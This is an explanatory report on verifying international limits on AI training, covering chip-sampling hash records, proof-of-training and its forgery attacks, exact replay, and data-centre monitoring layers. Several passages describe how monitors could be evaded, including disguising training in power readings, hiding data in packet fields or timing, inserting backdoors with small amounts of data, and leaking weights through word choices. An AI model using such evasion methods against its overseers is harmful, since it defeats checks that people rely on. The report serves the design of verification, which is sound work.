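Organisations' inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of states' own inspectors. This may be because a permanent organisation can maintain such equipment more easily, or because governments create organisations mainly for treaties that need constant monitoring. The data show only associations, so they cannot establish whether having an organisation leads to more remote monitoring.

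An agreement between only the United States and China would fit the bilateral pattern, with each country's inspectors visiting the other's data centres. Third-party inspectors become more likely if other countries join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would copy the bilateral treaties' bans on concealment and on interference with the other side's satellites and sensors in a multilateral AI treaty. All ten interference bans and all seven concealment bans in the database are bilateral. Under a concealment ban, building a fake factory around a data centre to disguise its cooling equipment would itself be a violation.

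### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker argues that if governments prepare early, most of the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training would be ones that nuclear inspectors have already handled. Both kinds of inspector have to account for items with civilian uses, check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and withstand deception by a state. The Soviet Union and the United States told each other where their missile bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the addresses of data centres.

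He finds other tasks harder. Inspectors may have to determine from software, hardware or trained models whether a computation was permitted, and nuclear arms control offers no precedent for that. Governments had also seen what nuclear weapons do before they accepted inspections, whereas some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when he wrote.

Early on, researchers must develop affordable, secure ways to check a chip's compliance without revealing its user's data. Governments should also set up a limited inspection system before they need a strict one, with powers they can extend quickly. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Changes to IAEA inspections that needed only a majority vote came much faster than those that every country had to ratify.

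To estimate the workload, Baker uses a version of the sampling formula:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of chips to check, P the detection probability, M the number of chips in a serious violation and N the total number of chips. If there are 2.5 billion chips in the world, a 90% chance of detecting a violation of 100,000 chips requires 58,000 checks a year, and a violation of 10,000 chips requires 580,000. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its stocktaking inspections. If there were 20.2 million chips, the 10,000-chip violation would require about 4,650 checks.

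These results suggest that counting declared chips is affordable. Baker's optimism about the rest of the problem depends on whether researchers develop the compliance checks he calls for. He also relies on the record of the strongest nuclear inspection systems, which have had no known major failure. But he concedes that neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught such an attempt. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which a treaty on AI chips would regulate, though his evidence is largely public.

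### Where chips differ from missiles

The most serious difference is that chip inspectors need to know how a chip is used and by whom, while the methods that worked for missiles establish what an object is and where it is. Once the INF Treaty's deadline had passed, an SS-20 was a violation whatever its owner intended to do with it, but the same H100 can run medical research and then a forbidden training job. Its user may also be in another country, so inspectors who visited only American and Chinese territory would miss Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia.

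Chips also emit no radiation for a detector to pick up, and they become obsolete quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical-weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A treaty that named particular chips would soon be out of date, so a technical body should be able to update the list without a new ratification. Obsolescence also helps inspectors, because hidden chips lose most of their value within several years, while plutonium that a country hid before signing will still be usable in a century. Baker suggests that holders could store retired chips until they are useless, instead of destroying them in front of inspectors.

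Skilled inspectors are expensive but probably affordable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. Paying 100 AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a third of what the IAEA budgeted for verification in 2022. Retention may be a bigger problem than cost. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years of service, and AI inspectors could leave for companies they had just inspected.

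A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, which would make it easier to monitor production at the factory gates, as inspectors did at only three missile factories under the INF Treaty and START. However, the missile factories at Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah, were on the two parties' own territory, and each side accepted foreign inspectors partly so that its own could stay at the other's factory. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which could not easily join a treaty as a state. Gate monitoring would also miss the millions of chips already sold.

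Heavy power use also makes large data centres easier to detect. Satellites may spot their substations and cooling equipment, as they spotted missile silos, but the images could not show whether the computing inside was permitted.

### Challenge inspections and automatic triggers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection by the OPCW anywhere in another member's territory. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member is publicly known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997.

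Inspections would be harder to approve under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, because at least 30 of 51 council members would have to agree. The IAEA's special inspections are also rare. Baker explains that states generally consider them appropriate only when the agency already has credible evidence of a violation, although the inspections are supposed to help it find such evidence.

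Even the chemical weapons procedure has gone unused, so difficult votes cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the risk falls on the accuser. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if the suspect has cleaned up in time, inspectors will find nothing, which embarrasses the accuser and protects the cheat. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return. Complaining privately or leaking to the press is less risky.

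Andersson Sundén and colleagues emphasise protection by a great power as a reason some suspects have not faced challenge inspections. Syria is consistent with this. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 with Russian backing, and later attacks there led to fact-finding missions but no challenge inspection. But their article lists no cases and does not explain how they reached the conclusion. If states have not requested a challenge inspection of anyone, protection by a great power cannot explain why they spared particular suspects.

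The article's proposed automatic triggers would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use from a monitoring network. The IAEA's experience supports taking the decision to inspect away from rival governments. The agency decides when to request a visit under the Additional Protocol, and it requests these visits far more often than special inspections.

False alarms would be common. If the network reviewed 500 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would make 60 visits a year to honest operators. If one operator cheated and the network caught it, 60 of the 61 visits would find nothing wrong. An inspectorate could manage this many visits, and they might help, because an inspection would no longer imply an accusation. But a government whose companies had received several pointless visits would press for a higher threshold, which would also let more violations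 through.

Electricity readings from data centres are easier to manipulate than the data used to monitor the nuclear test ban. The test ban's sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and a country cannot stop a large underground explosion from shaking the ground. A data centre, however, can keep its electricity use steady by running meaningless calculations between jobs, so that a forbidden training run causes no jump. Inspectors should therefore also visit some sites at random, including ones with normal readings.

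With an automatic trigger, no government has to make the first accusation, but governments still have to decide what to do if the suspected country keeps the inspectors out. A great power that protects an ally from a challenge inspection can protect it then too. The treaty could reduce delay by making refusal a violation after a fixed number of days and listing the consequences in advance, such as a halt to chip deliveries. Halting deliveries would put much less pressure on a country that makes its own chips than on one that imports them.

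## Checking a declared training run by sampling chips

An inspector can count chips without knowing what they have computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Harvard researcher Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to find out afterwards. Each AI chip would keep small records of the models it had worked on. Inspectors would read these records on a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to explain each record. Many later proposals contain some version of this idea. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that four included cryptographic proof of training. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have built the whole scheme.

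### What a training run leaves behind

Training usually starts from random weights, the numbers that make up a model. In each step the chips process a batch of data, measure the model's error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers regularly save a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find other data with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of secret weights without revealing them, but cannot later pass off different weights as the ones that were hashed.

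### Records, transcripts and inspections

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware hashes the weights in its memory at random moments and stores the hash for inspectors. The moments must be unpredictable, because an owner who knew them in advance could clear the memory first. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip hashes only the part it holds.

The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. For any record that inspectors later find, the developer must be able to produce the exact weights behind it, either by saving them when the record was made or by recomputing them bit for bit.

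Inspectors then draw chips at random from a register, check each one for tampering and read its hashes. Avellar describes a similar measure for export controls, in which chip users must return selected chips at short notice. Avellar rates it as highly effective but novel and relatively invasive.

For each hash of a chip's weights, the developer has to show where in a declared run the chip held those weights. A hash that fits no declared run is evidence of undeclared work. Inspectors can find a forbidden run this way without knowing anything about it, because the developer has to account for every hash.

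A matching hash shows that the declared weights were on the chip, but the developer may still be lying about how it trained them. Inspectors therefore re-execute parts of the transcript. They load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the result with the declared checkpoint. They cannot instead retrain the model from new random starting weights, because two honest runs of the same procedure end in different, equally valid weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains.

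As an added safeguard, *SciCheck* has the developer post the dataset, model design and settings before training starts, which makes it harder to invent a history of the run afterwards.

Inspectors have to trust the hardware that repeats the training to compute correctly, and the developer has to trust it to keep the data and weights secret. Computing infrastructure that rival states both trust is "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart.

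The register must track each chip from the factory through every sale to its destruction, because inspectors can only sample chips listed in it.

### How many chips to sample

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and a forbidden run used 10,000 of them. If every one of the 10,000 holds a telling record, a random sample of 30 includes at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

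If only half of these chips hold such a record, the share of chips with a useful record falls from 10% to 5%, and inspectors need to check about 59 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The length of the run determines how many chips hold a record. If the firmware makes λ records a day on average, at random times, the share r of the chips in a run of T days that hold at least one record is

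r = 1 − e^(−λ × T)

If each chip saves a record once every ten days on average (λ = 0.1 per day), a seven-day run leaves at least one record on about half its chips, and a 30-day run does so on about 95%.

| Chips used, out of 100,000 | Length of run | Share of used chips with a record | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 days | 95% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 50% | about 58 |
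| 10,000 | 1 day | 10% | about 310 |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 95% | about 310 |
| 1,000 | 300 days | nearly 100% | about 300 |

A developer could replace a 30-day run on 10,000 chips with a 300-day run on 1,000 chips. Inspectors would then need ten times as many checks, but they would also have more time. If they checked 30 chips every month, they would have roughly a 60% chance of finding the run within three months and a 95% chance by the time it ended. Whether they would find it early enough depends on how much of the model's value comes from the last months of training.

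At 40% utilisation, either version of this run on H100s would perform about 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than this amount have "high impact capabilities". Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model in the title of Shavit's paper, took only about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could repeat Chinchilla's training run in less than two days, and inspectors would need about 190 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

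More frequent records would make short runs easier to catch. Each hash takes up almost no space, but the developer has to be able to reproduce the weights behind it, so frequent records mainly burden honest developers.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Finding a 30-day run on 10,000 of them would take about 6,400 checks. If inspectors checked one record per chip and honest owners could not explain one record in a thousand, for instance because a disk had failed, those checks would also produce about six false alarms.

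### Catching a false transcript

A developer who trained on forbidden data would want to forge a transcript in which permitted data leads to the same weights. Research on such forgeries began with disputes over who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that owners log intermediate versions of a model and the data used between them. It argued that forging this log would take as much computation as training, because training steps are hard to reverse.

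Five months later, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced valid-looking proofs with much less computation than training requires. They altered data points until training on them seemed to generate the weights they wanted. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven original authors, concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can build a provably robust check without a better understanding of how training works.

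An agreement between states needs even stronger protection against forged proofs. A model thief gains little from a forgery that takes more resources than training his own model, but a government hiding a forbidden run might willingly spend that much.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines several tests to make forgery harder. The developer must hash the whole dataset and use the hash to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one data point changes both, so a forger can no longer tailor data to fit existing weights.

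Their second test uses the fact that a model performs slightly better on data it has just seen. For a data point d and a given checkpoint, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

where loss measures the model's error. If the developer really trained on d between two checkpoints, memorisation usually jumps at the second one. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern. Checking 1% of the data was enough to see it in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The researchers put the cost of the new tests at 1.3% of the original training compute.

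If a stretch of the transcript looks suspicious, inspectors can repeat it and calculate

error = distance between repeated and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved

The average covers both the reported and the repeated training. Inspectors have to accept errors below some limit because ordinary hardware never gives exactly the same result twice.

The researchers then tried to defeat their own tests. When they joined two separate training runs, the weights jumped at the join and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. Filling the gap with averages of two checkpoints gave a smooth loss curve, but the memorisation pattern disappeared. Secretly added data was harder to find, because inspectors cannot test for memorisation of data they do not have. Even so, adding 5% computer code to the data for one stretch of training made the weights move suspiciously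 far, and repeating that stretch confirmed the discrepancy.

Several attacks remain unsolved. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places, or small direct changes to the weights. Either could give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. False statements about the training settings might also hide larger changes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the researchers tested their defences only against single attacks, not combinations.

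How much these gaps matter depends on the rule. A developer who wanted to exceed a limit on total operations by a wide margin would have to hide a lot of training, which would affect many parts of the transcript. A ban on teaching a model a particular skill is harder to verify if a developer could break it with a small amount of hidden data.

Repeating more of the training improves the chance of catching falsification, but the computation needed depends on how many checkpoints the developer saved. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints. If a developer falsified one of them, repeating one at random would have a 1-in-18 chance of exposing it. If a run had 1,800 stretches and 10% were false, repeating 29 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one, using about 1.6% of the run's computation. However, the developer would have to store 1,800 checkpoints, each of which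 can take up terabytes for a large model.

### Replaying training to the last bit

Cheaters can exploit the margin of error that inspectors allow. *OVIG* (2026) warns that this becomes easier as inspectors repeat longer stretches of training at a time. Shavit's hashes allow no margin, so a developer can recompute the weights behind a record only if training is exactly repeatable.

Repeating the same training computation on different chips normally produces slightly different weights, because computers round the result of each addition and different chips add long sums in different orders. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but it gets 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first.

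In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every sum and the sequence of random numbers. An auditor can replay any step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. The team published the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and hopes that many volunteers will together verify the whole run.

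*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested exact replay on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The test used models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all 2,100 replayed steps matched. Making the steps repeatable added 9–11% to the training time.

These experiments make a central part of Shavit's scheme look much more practical than it did in 2023. But the largest models are far bigger than those in the experiments, and developers tune their training systems for speed. *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in such systems. It instead compares the changes each training step makes to the weights, allowing for differences between machines that arise without cheating.

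Exact replay also exposes a change only if someone replays the step that contains it. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor, so inspectors who replay a random sample of steps would probably miss it. They propose having volunteers replay every step, but that would not work for a model whose weights and data are secret.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle let inspectors verify a computation without repeating it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that needs less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each update of a model with a trillion weights could take about a day, and training needs many thousands of updates.

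Liu and Sharma's own system is closer to Shavit's records. It fingerprints the weights after every update and replays a random selection of updates. On a model with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. But the program that signs the fingerprints runs on the developer's machines, and the system is secure only if the developer cannot forge or alter that program.

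### The assumptions in 2026

Shavit's scheme relies on a similar assumption about firmware, which is not justified for existing chips. H100s already count their operations, but Ansari points out that the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari says dedicated on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If chip companies started now, metering could be widely deployed between about mid-2032 and late 2034.

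Scher and Thiergart describe a potentially faster route, in which a separate secure processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Other researchers would avoid trusting a chip at all. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording network traffic.

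Ansari argues that hardware should make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, rather than impossible. Sampling can work even if inspectors miss some of the tampering. If a developer had to tamper with 10,000 of 100,000 chips, and an examination recognised tampering half the time, inspectors would again need only about 59 checks for a 95% chance of detecting it.

Spreading a run over many sites does not weaken the sampling, because the formula depends on the number of chips, not their location. But it makes inspections more expensive and the register more important. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so an agreement that exempted small data centres would leave a gap.

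Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, is a more serious problem. Developers now use it much more than when Shavit wrote. The model produces the training data during the run, so a developer cannot fix the order of the data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. To verify such a run, inspectors would also have to check how the model generated its attempts and how the developer scored them.

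Chips running a permitted model can also generate attempts for training a forbidden one. Their hashes would all match a declared model, because a hash identifies only the weights, not what happens to the output. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore suggests accounting for more than 95% of all computation, so that developers could secretly use at most 5% this way.

The same limitation applies to computing after training. A developer can improve a model's results without changing its weights by running it longer on each question. Inspectors could use Shavit's records to discover that 10,000 chips had run an undeclared model, but not that a declared model had been used for forbidden work for a month. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover computing after training, which would require inspectors to examine what models do as well as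 how developers trained them.

Inspectors also want to know when chips that supposedly serve customers are really training a model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rhythm that training steps produce in a building's electricity use. In simulations with at least two power readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate.

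The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss. The method may work less well in real data centres, but inspectors could use its readings to decide where to sample more chips.

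## Monitoring all work in a declared data centre

A record of the weights on a chip cannot show whether a permitted model was used for forbidden work. Two reports from 2025 examine ways to account for everything the chips in a declared data centre do. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, describe six kinds of evidence that inspectors could combine. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by a group led by Ben Harack of the University of Oxford, surveys five families of AI agreements and describes two ways to verify rules on computing. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that hides data from the machine's owner and can prove which program ran. The other uses purpose-built hardware to record a data centre's network traffic. In both,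 computers in a second data centre, which both sides have verified, would check the records.

The RAND design covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The Oxford group deliberately assumes a harder problem, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules also apply to secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

### Six layers of evidence

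Baker and colleagues call each kind of evidence a layer. A complete layer could verify compliance without the others, at least in principle.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the parties must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data on the chip, reported in signed certificates | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Someone extracts the chip's key or exploits a design flaw |
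| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps | Data take an unmonitored route, or encryption hides them |
| Physical sensors plus re-execution | Power use and heat, and a sample of declared jobs | The makers of the sensors and whoever runs the checking computers | A secret job fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Inspectors, to protect employees' identities | Only a few loyal people know of the violation |
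| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' answers | Interviewers, to keep to agreed questions | Employees lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, computer break-ins | The state that collects the information | The suspect hides its work well, or the agency slants its findings |

Security features in the chip can monitor its work most closely. Secure boot, for example, makes a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for every job. But such features have a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

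Network taps can be added to existing data centres. They would work best on the links between individual chips, but those links are proprietary and a chip's memory sits in the same package, so tapping there would require redesigning the hardware. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less data. Baker and colleagues also list the unsolved software problem of establishing from the captured data that the chips ran only the declared program.

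Sensors supply the readings for the chip-hour balance, which is uncertain because it depends on how efficiently each job ran. The same layer includes re-execution because a power meter cannot show whether the declared jobs are real.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project has many potential witnesses. To protect them, an agreement could require the operator to send all relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, a whistleblower's would not stand out. A government could still give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, and the number of witnesses will fall if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

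### One declared job, step by step

Suppose a company declares that it uses 8,000 chips to answer customers' questions with a model that has passed an agreed safety test. The steps below follow the Oxford group's network-based approach and use the gateway device that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies.

1. The company gives the inspectors hashes of the model's weights and code, which commit it to that version.
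2. A customer's question arrives in encrypted form. A server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it and passes it through the gateway, which is the only permitted connection between the chips and the outside world. The gateway hashes the question and later the answer, and sends the hashes to the inspectors, who record the time. The company stores the full text.
3. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. For each one, the company has to produce the text behind it and the settings of the job. A text that does not give the same hash is evidence of a false record.
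4. The company sends these data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre.
5. Computers there run the declared model on the same question and compare the answers. They can also test whether the model and its use comply with the agreement.
6. A short result comes out, in the simplest case "pass" or "fail".

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. As with chips, the total number of records makes no difference.

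The gateway also has to stop hidden messages. Every internet packet has fields, such as port numbers, whose values the sender can choose fairly freely. A company could hide the results of a secret job in these values or in tiny variations in packet timing. The gateway therefore overwrites the fields with random numbers and evens out the timing. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so neither can choose them.

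This design makes it hard to get results out of the building, but it does not prevent a secret computation inside. Someone could carry the results out on a storage device or use them on site, so inspectors also have to monitor the building and everyone who leaves it. Customers can also send in hidden instructions, because they may type anything and the gateway does not rewrite it.

### What keeps weights and customer data from inspectors

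In normal operation the inspectors receive only hashes, and the company can check this. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the company a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspectors. The company can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the gateway sent nothing else. Neither side needs to trust a processor that the other side supplied.

The neutral data centre is harder to arrange, because the complete weights and some customers' questions have to go there. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and run the computers, so that they can rely on the results, while the company controls the space around the computers. The company would search people on their way out and block radio signals with metal shielding to limit what leaves.

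If inspectors see only a "pass" or "fail" for each test, even dishonest ones could learn little. If they rigged 3,200 tests so that each result revealed one bit of the company's data, they would obtain 400 bytes, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 trillion bytes. But 400 bytes is enough for several encryption keys, so releasing one verdict for the whole sample would be safer.

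When a test fails for an unclear reason, a single verdict is of little help, so the inspectors will ask for details. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or customer data. Human auditors would routinely need such details to design their next test. An AI system could do the same work inside the data centre and have its memory wiped afterwards, if both sides considered it reliable enough.

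The inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knew them in advance could prepare the model for them. The company could agree to secret questions on condition that the tests only run the model and never read individual weights.

Customers may object to the company keeping their questions, since some AI companies now offer not to store them. To protect privacy, the company could delete the text after a few days, large customers could keep their own records, or the inspectors could select hashes at random and have the company store only the matching text. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage costs around 0.01% as much as running the model.

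An agreement could also exempt small customers from checks, but this would create a loophole. The company could give these customers answers from a smaller model than the one they paid for, and use the computing time it saved for something else. Small customers might not notice the switch.

### Re-executing a model's answers

An inspector who reruns a language model to check a reported output may get a different text even if the report was honest. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and then using random numbers to choose one. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector who has the seed can generate the same numbers. Even then, small rounding differences between machines can change a close choice, after which the two texts diverge.

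Baker and colleagues suggest removing the differences between the original run and the inspector's replay. The operator would record every random seed and calculate with whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. In some models, the path a question takes through the model depends on which other questions the chips are processing with it, so the inspector has to replay the whole batch.

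Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, accept the differences and measure them instead. Their method compares each token in an answer with the one that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. Because the seed determines nearly every token, a provider would struggle to use a different model unnoticed. The researchers tested the method on sampling errors, simulated bugs and models whose weights had been cut to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. 300 tokens were enough to tell the 4-bit models' answers from correct ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

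Checking an answer should also take less computing time than generating it. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), chips typically process existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as they produce new text, because they can work on all the tokens at once. An inspector already has the whole answer, so can process it at the faster rate.

Bugs and memory savings come from careless or thrifty providers, but a state would design its deception around the test. For example, it could hide information in a model's answers by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. The same paper examines the threat of a server leaking the model's weights this way.

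Constant checking causes a statistical problem here. If each answer had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest operator would face at least one false alarm in 250 answers about 92% of the time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) avoids this with a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1 and changes with each answer, and for an honest operator it does not grow on average. For any chosen false alarm rate α,

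P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An inspector who accuses an operator only when the score reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever accusing an honest one, no matter how many answers the test covers.

The researchers tried this test on four models, with servers that leaked information on purpose. It quickly caught every server that ignored the seed when choosing words. Servers that took the seed into account were harder to catch, and some that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 answers.

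How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would take about 130 trillion tokens, or more than four years at a million tokens a second. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, which a busy service produces in moments. The test can make stealing a whole model very slow, but it cannot prevent a small secret from leaking.

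Another weakness of re-execution is that it reproduces any trick in the operator's own code. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that copies finished weights out of its data instead of calculating them. An inspector who re-ran it would get the recorded result. Their main remedy is to require code to follow a standard structure, in which a step meant to adjust weights cannot do anything else. They admit that inventive cheats may find other tricks.

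### Telling training from other work

A simpler check would only establish whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find this difficult from power readings if a state was trying to hide training. They expect it to be easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code and can learn what each kind of job looks like on those chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham got more encouraging results in simulations, where they caught most disguised training runs within a day.

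Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit network traffic rather than interpret it. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to customers, which are short, but not the gradients (adjustments to all the weights) that chips have to exchange when they train a large model together.

As a rough example, if the group produces 100,000 tokens a second and each takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, it needs 20 megabytes a second of bandwidth. The gradients for a model with a trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once at that speed would take about 28 hours, so a training run with 10,000 exchanges would take over 30 years.

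Developers can partly get around the limit. If they exchanged gradients only once every 100 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, the exchanges would take 28 hours over the whole run. The model might learn less well, but research on training across distant sites aims to reduce that loss. The limit would also let through text that a permitted model generates for training another model elsewhere. But inspectors can enforce the limit without seeing any code, using equipment similar to what is already on the market.

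### How far independent layers help

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same violation with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If the failures have the same cause, the second and third layers add nothing, and the three together can miss the full 20%.

Reality will probably lie in between. Say that 5% of violations escape all three layers because of one shared flaw, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. Each still misses 20%, but together they miss

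0.05 + 0.95 × (0.15 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 5.4%

That is almost seven times the figure for independent layers, and most of it comes from the shared flaw, so finding that flaw would help more than adding a fourth layer.

Some of the six layers share weaknesses. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence from informants all fail if the few people who know of a violation stay loyal. Network taps and re-execution may both send their data to the same neutral data centre, where one compromised computer could falsify both results. A better set of three would combine a chip feature, a physical sensor and a whistleblower programme. These can also support each other, because an operator who wants to tamper with chips needs technicians, who could report the tampering.

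A party that cheats will also choose its method after studying the system, so its attempts will not be a random sample of violations. Baker and colleagues point out that it only has to defeat the weakest part. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres might lead it to use an undeclared one.

More layers also bring more false alarms. If any one layer can raise the alarm, three layers with a 1% false alarm rate each would wrongly flag an honest operator almost 3% of the time.

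### Espionage, cost, delay and abuse

A device that handles all of a company's traffic would be an ideal place for a spy to hide equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample. The Oxford group adds that monitoring devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make the chips together in an older factory. These measures suit a simple device but work less well for the neutral data centre, which needs fast AI chips that nobody can examine completely without destroying them. The data centre would also hold samples of both sides' most valuable models, and the Oxford group concedes that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states.

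The cost depends heavily on how precise the parties want the monitoring to be. One sensor for every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One for each rack would be much cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration gateway would cost a small team's salaries for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Storing the traffic at the edge of a data centre is also affordable. A 100-gigabit connection, a typical size there, carries at most about 1.1 petabytes a day in each direction. At the $45 per terabyte that Baker and colleagues assume, the drives to store a week of traffic in one direction would cost about $340,000. Taps between servers could each fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, so they would have to record samples.

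Customers would hardly notice a delay, because the checks take place after they have their answers. A more serious problem is that inspectors may detect a forbidden job only after it has ended. They can check more often, at roughly proportional cost, but this stops being useful once the diplomatic response takes longer than the checks. The Oxford report describes a stricter variant in which the hardware encrypts a newly trained model with one key from each side. The developer cannot use the model until the neutral data centre has checked it and the inspectors have released their key.

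That variant goes beyond detection and gives the inspecting side a veto. If the agreement collapsed during a dispute, the developer could lose a very expensive model. Chips that stop working without regular permission pose similar dangers. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such measure, or let the operator issue the permissions itself while inspectors watch. They would also exempt small-scale computing, so that the system is not used to monitor everybody, and they advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews. These limits depend on the strength of the agreement that contains them, and a government that already records all the traffic of its large data centres could later search the records for its critics.

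### Readiness in late 2026

The designers' estimates range from months to years, depending on the part.

| Part | Estimate | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Several years for new features to spread | Confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips |
| Network monitoring device | As little as several months of focused work | A published specification from June 2026 |
| Re-execution of answers | No date | Open-source software and tests on a few models |
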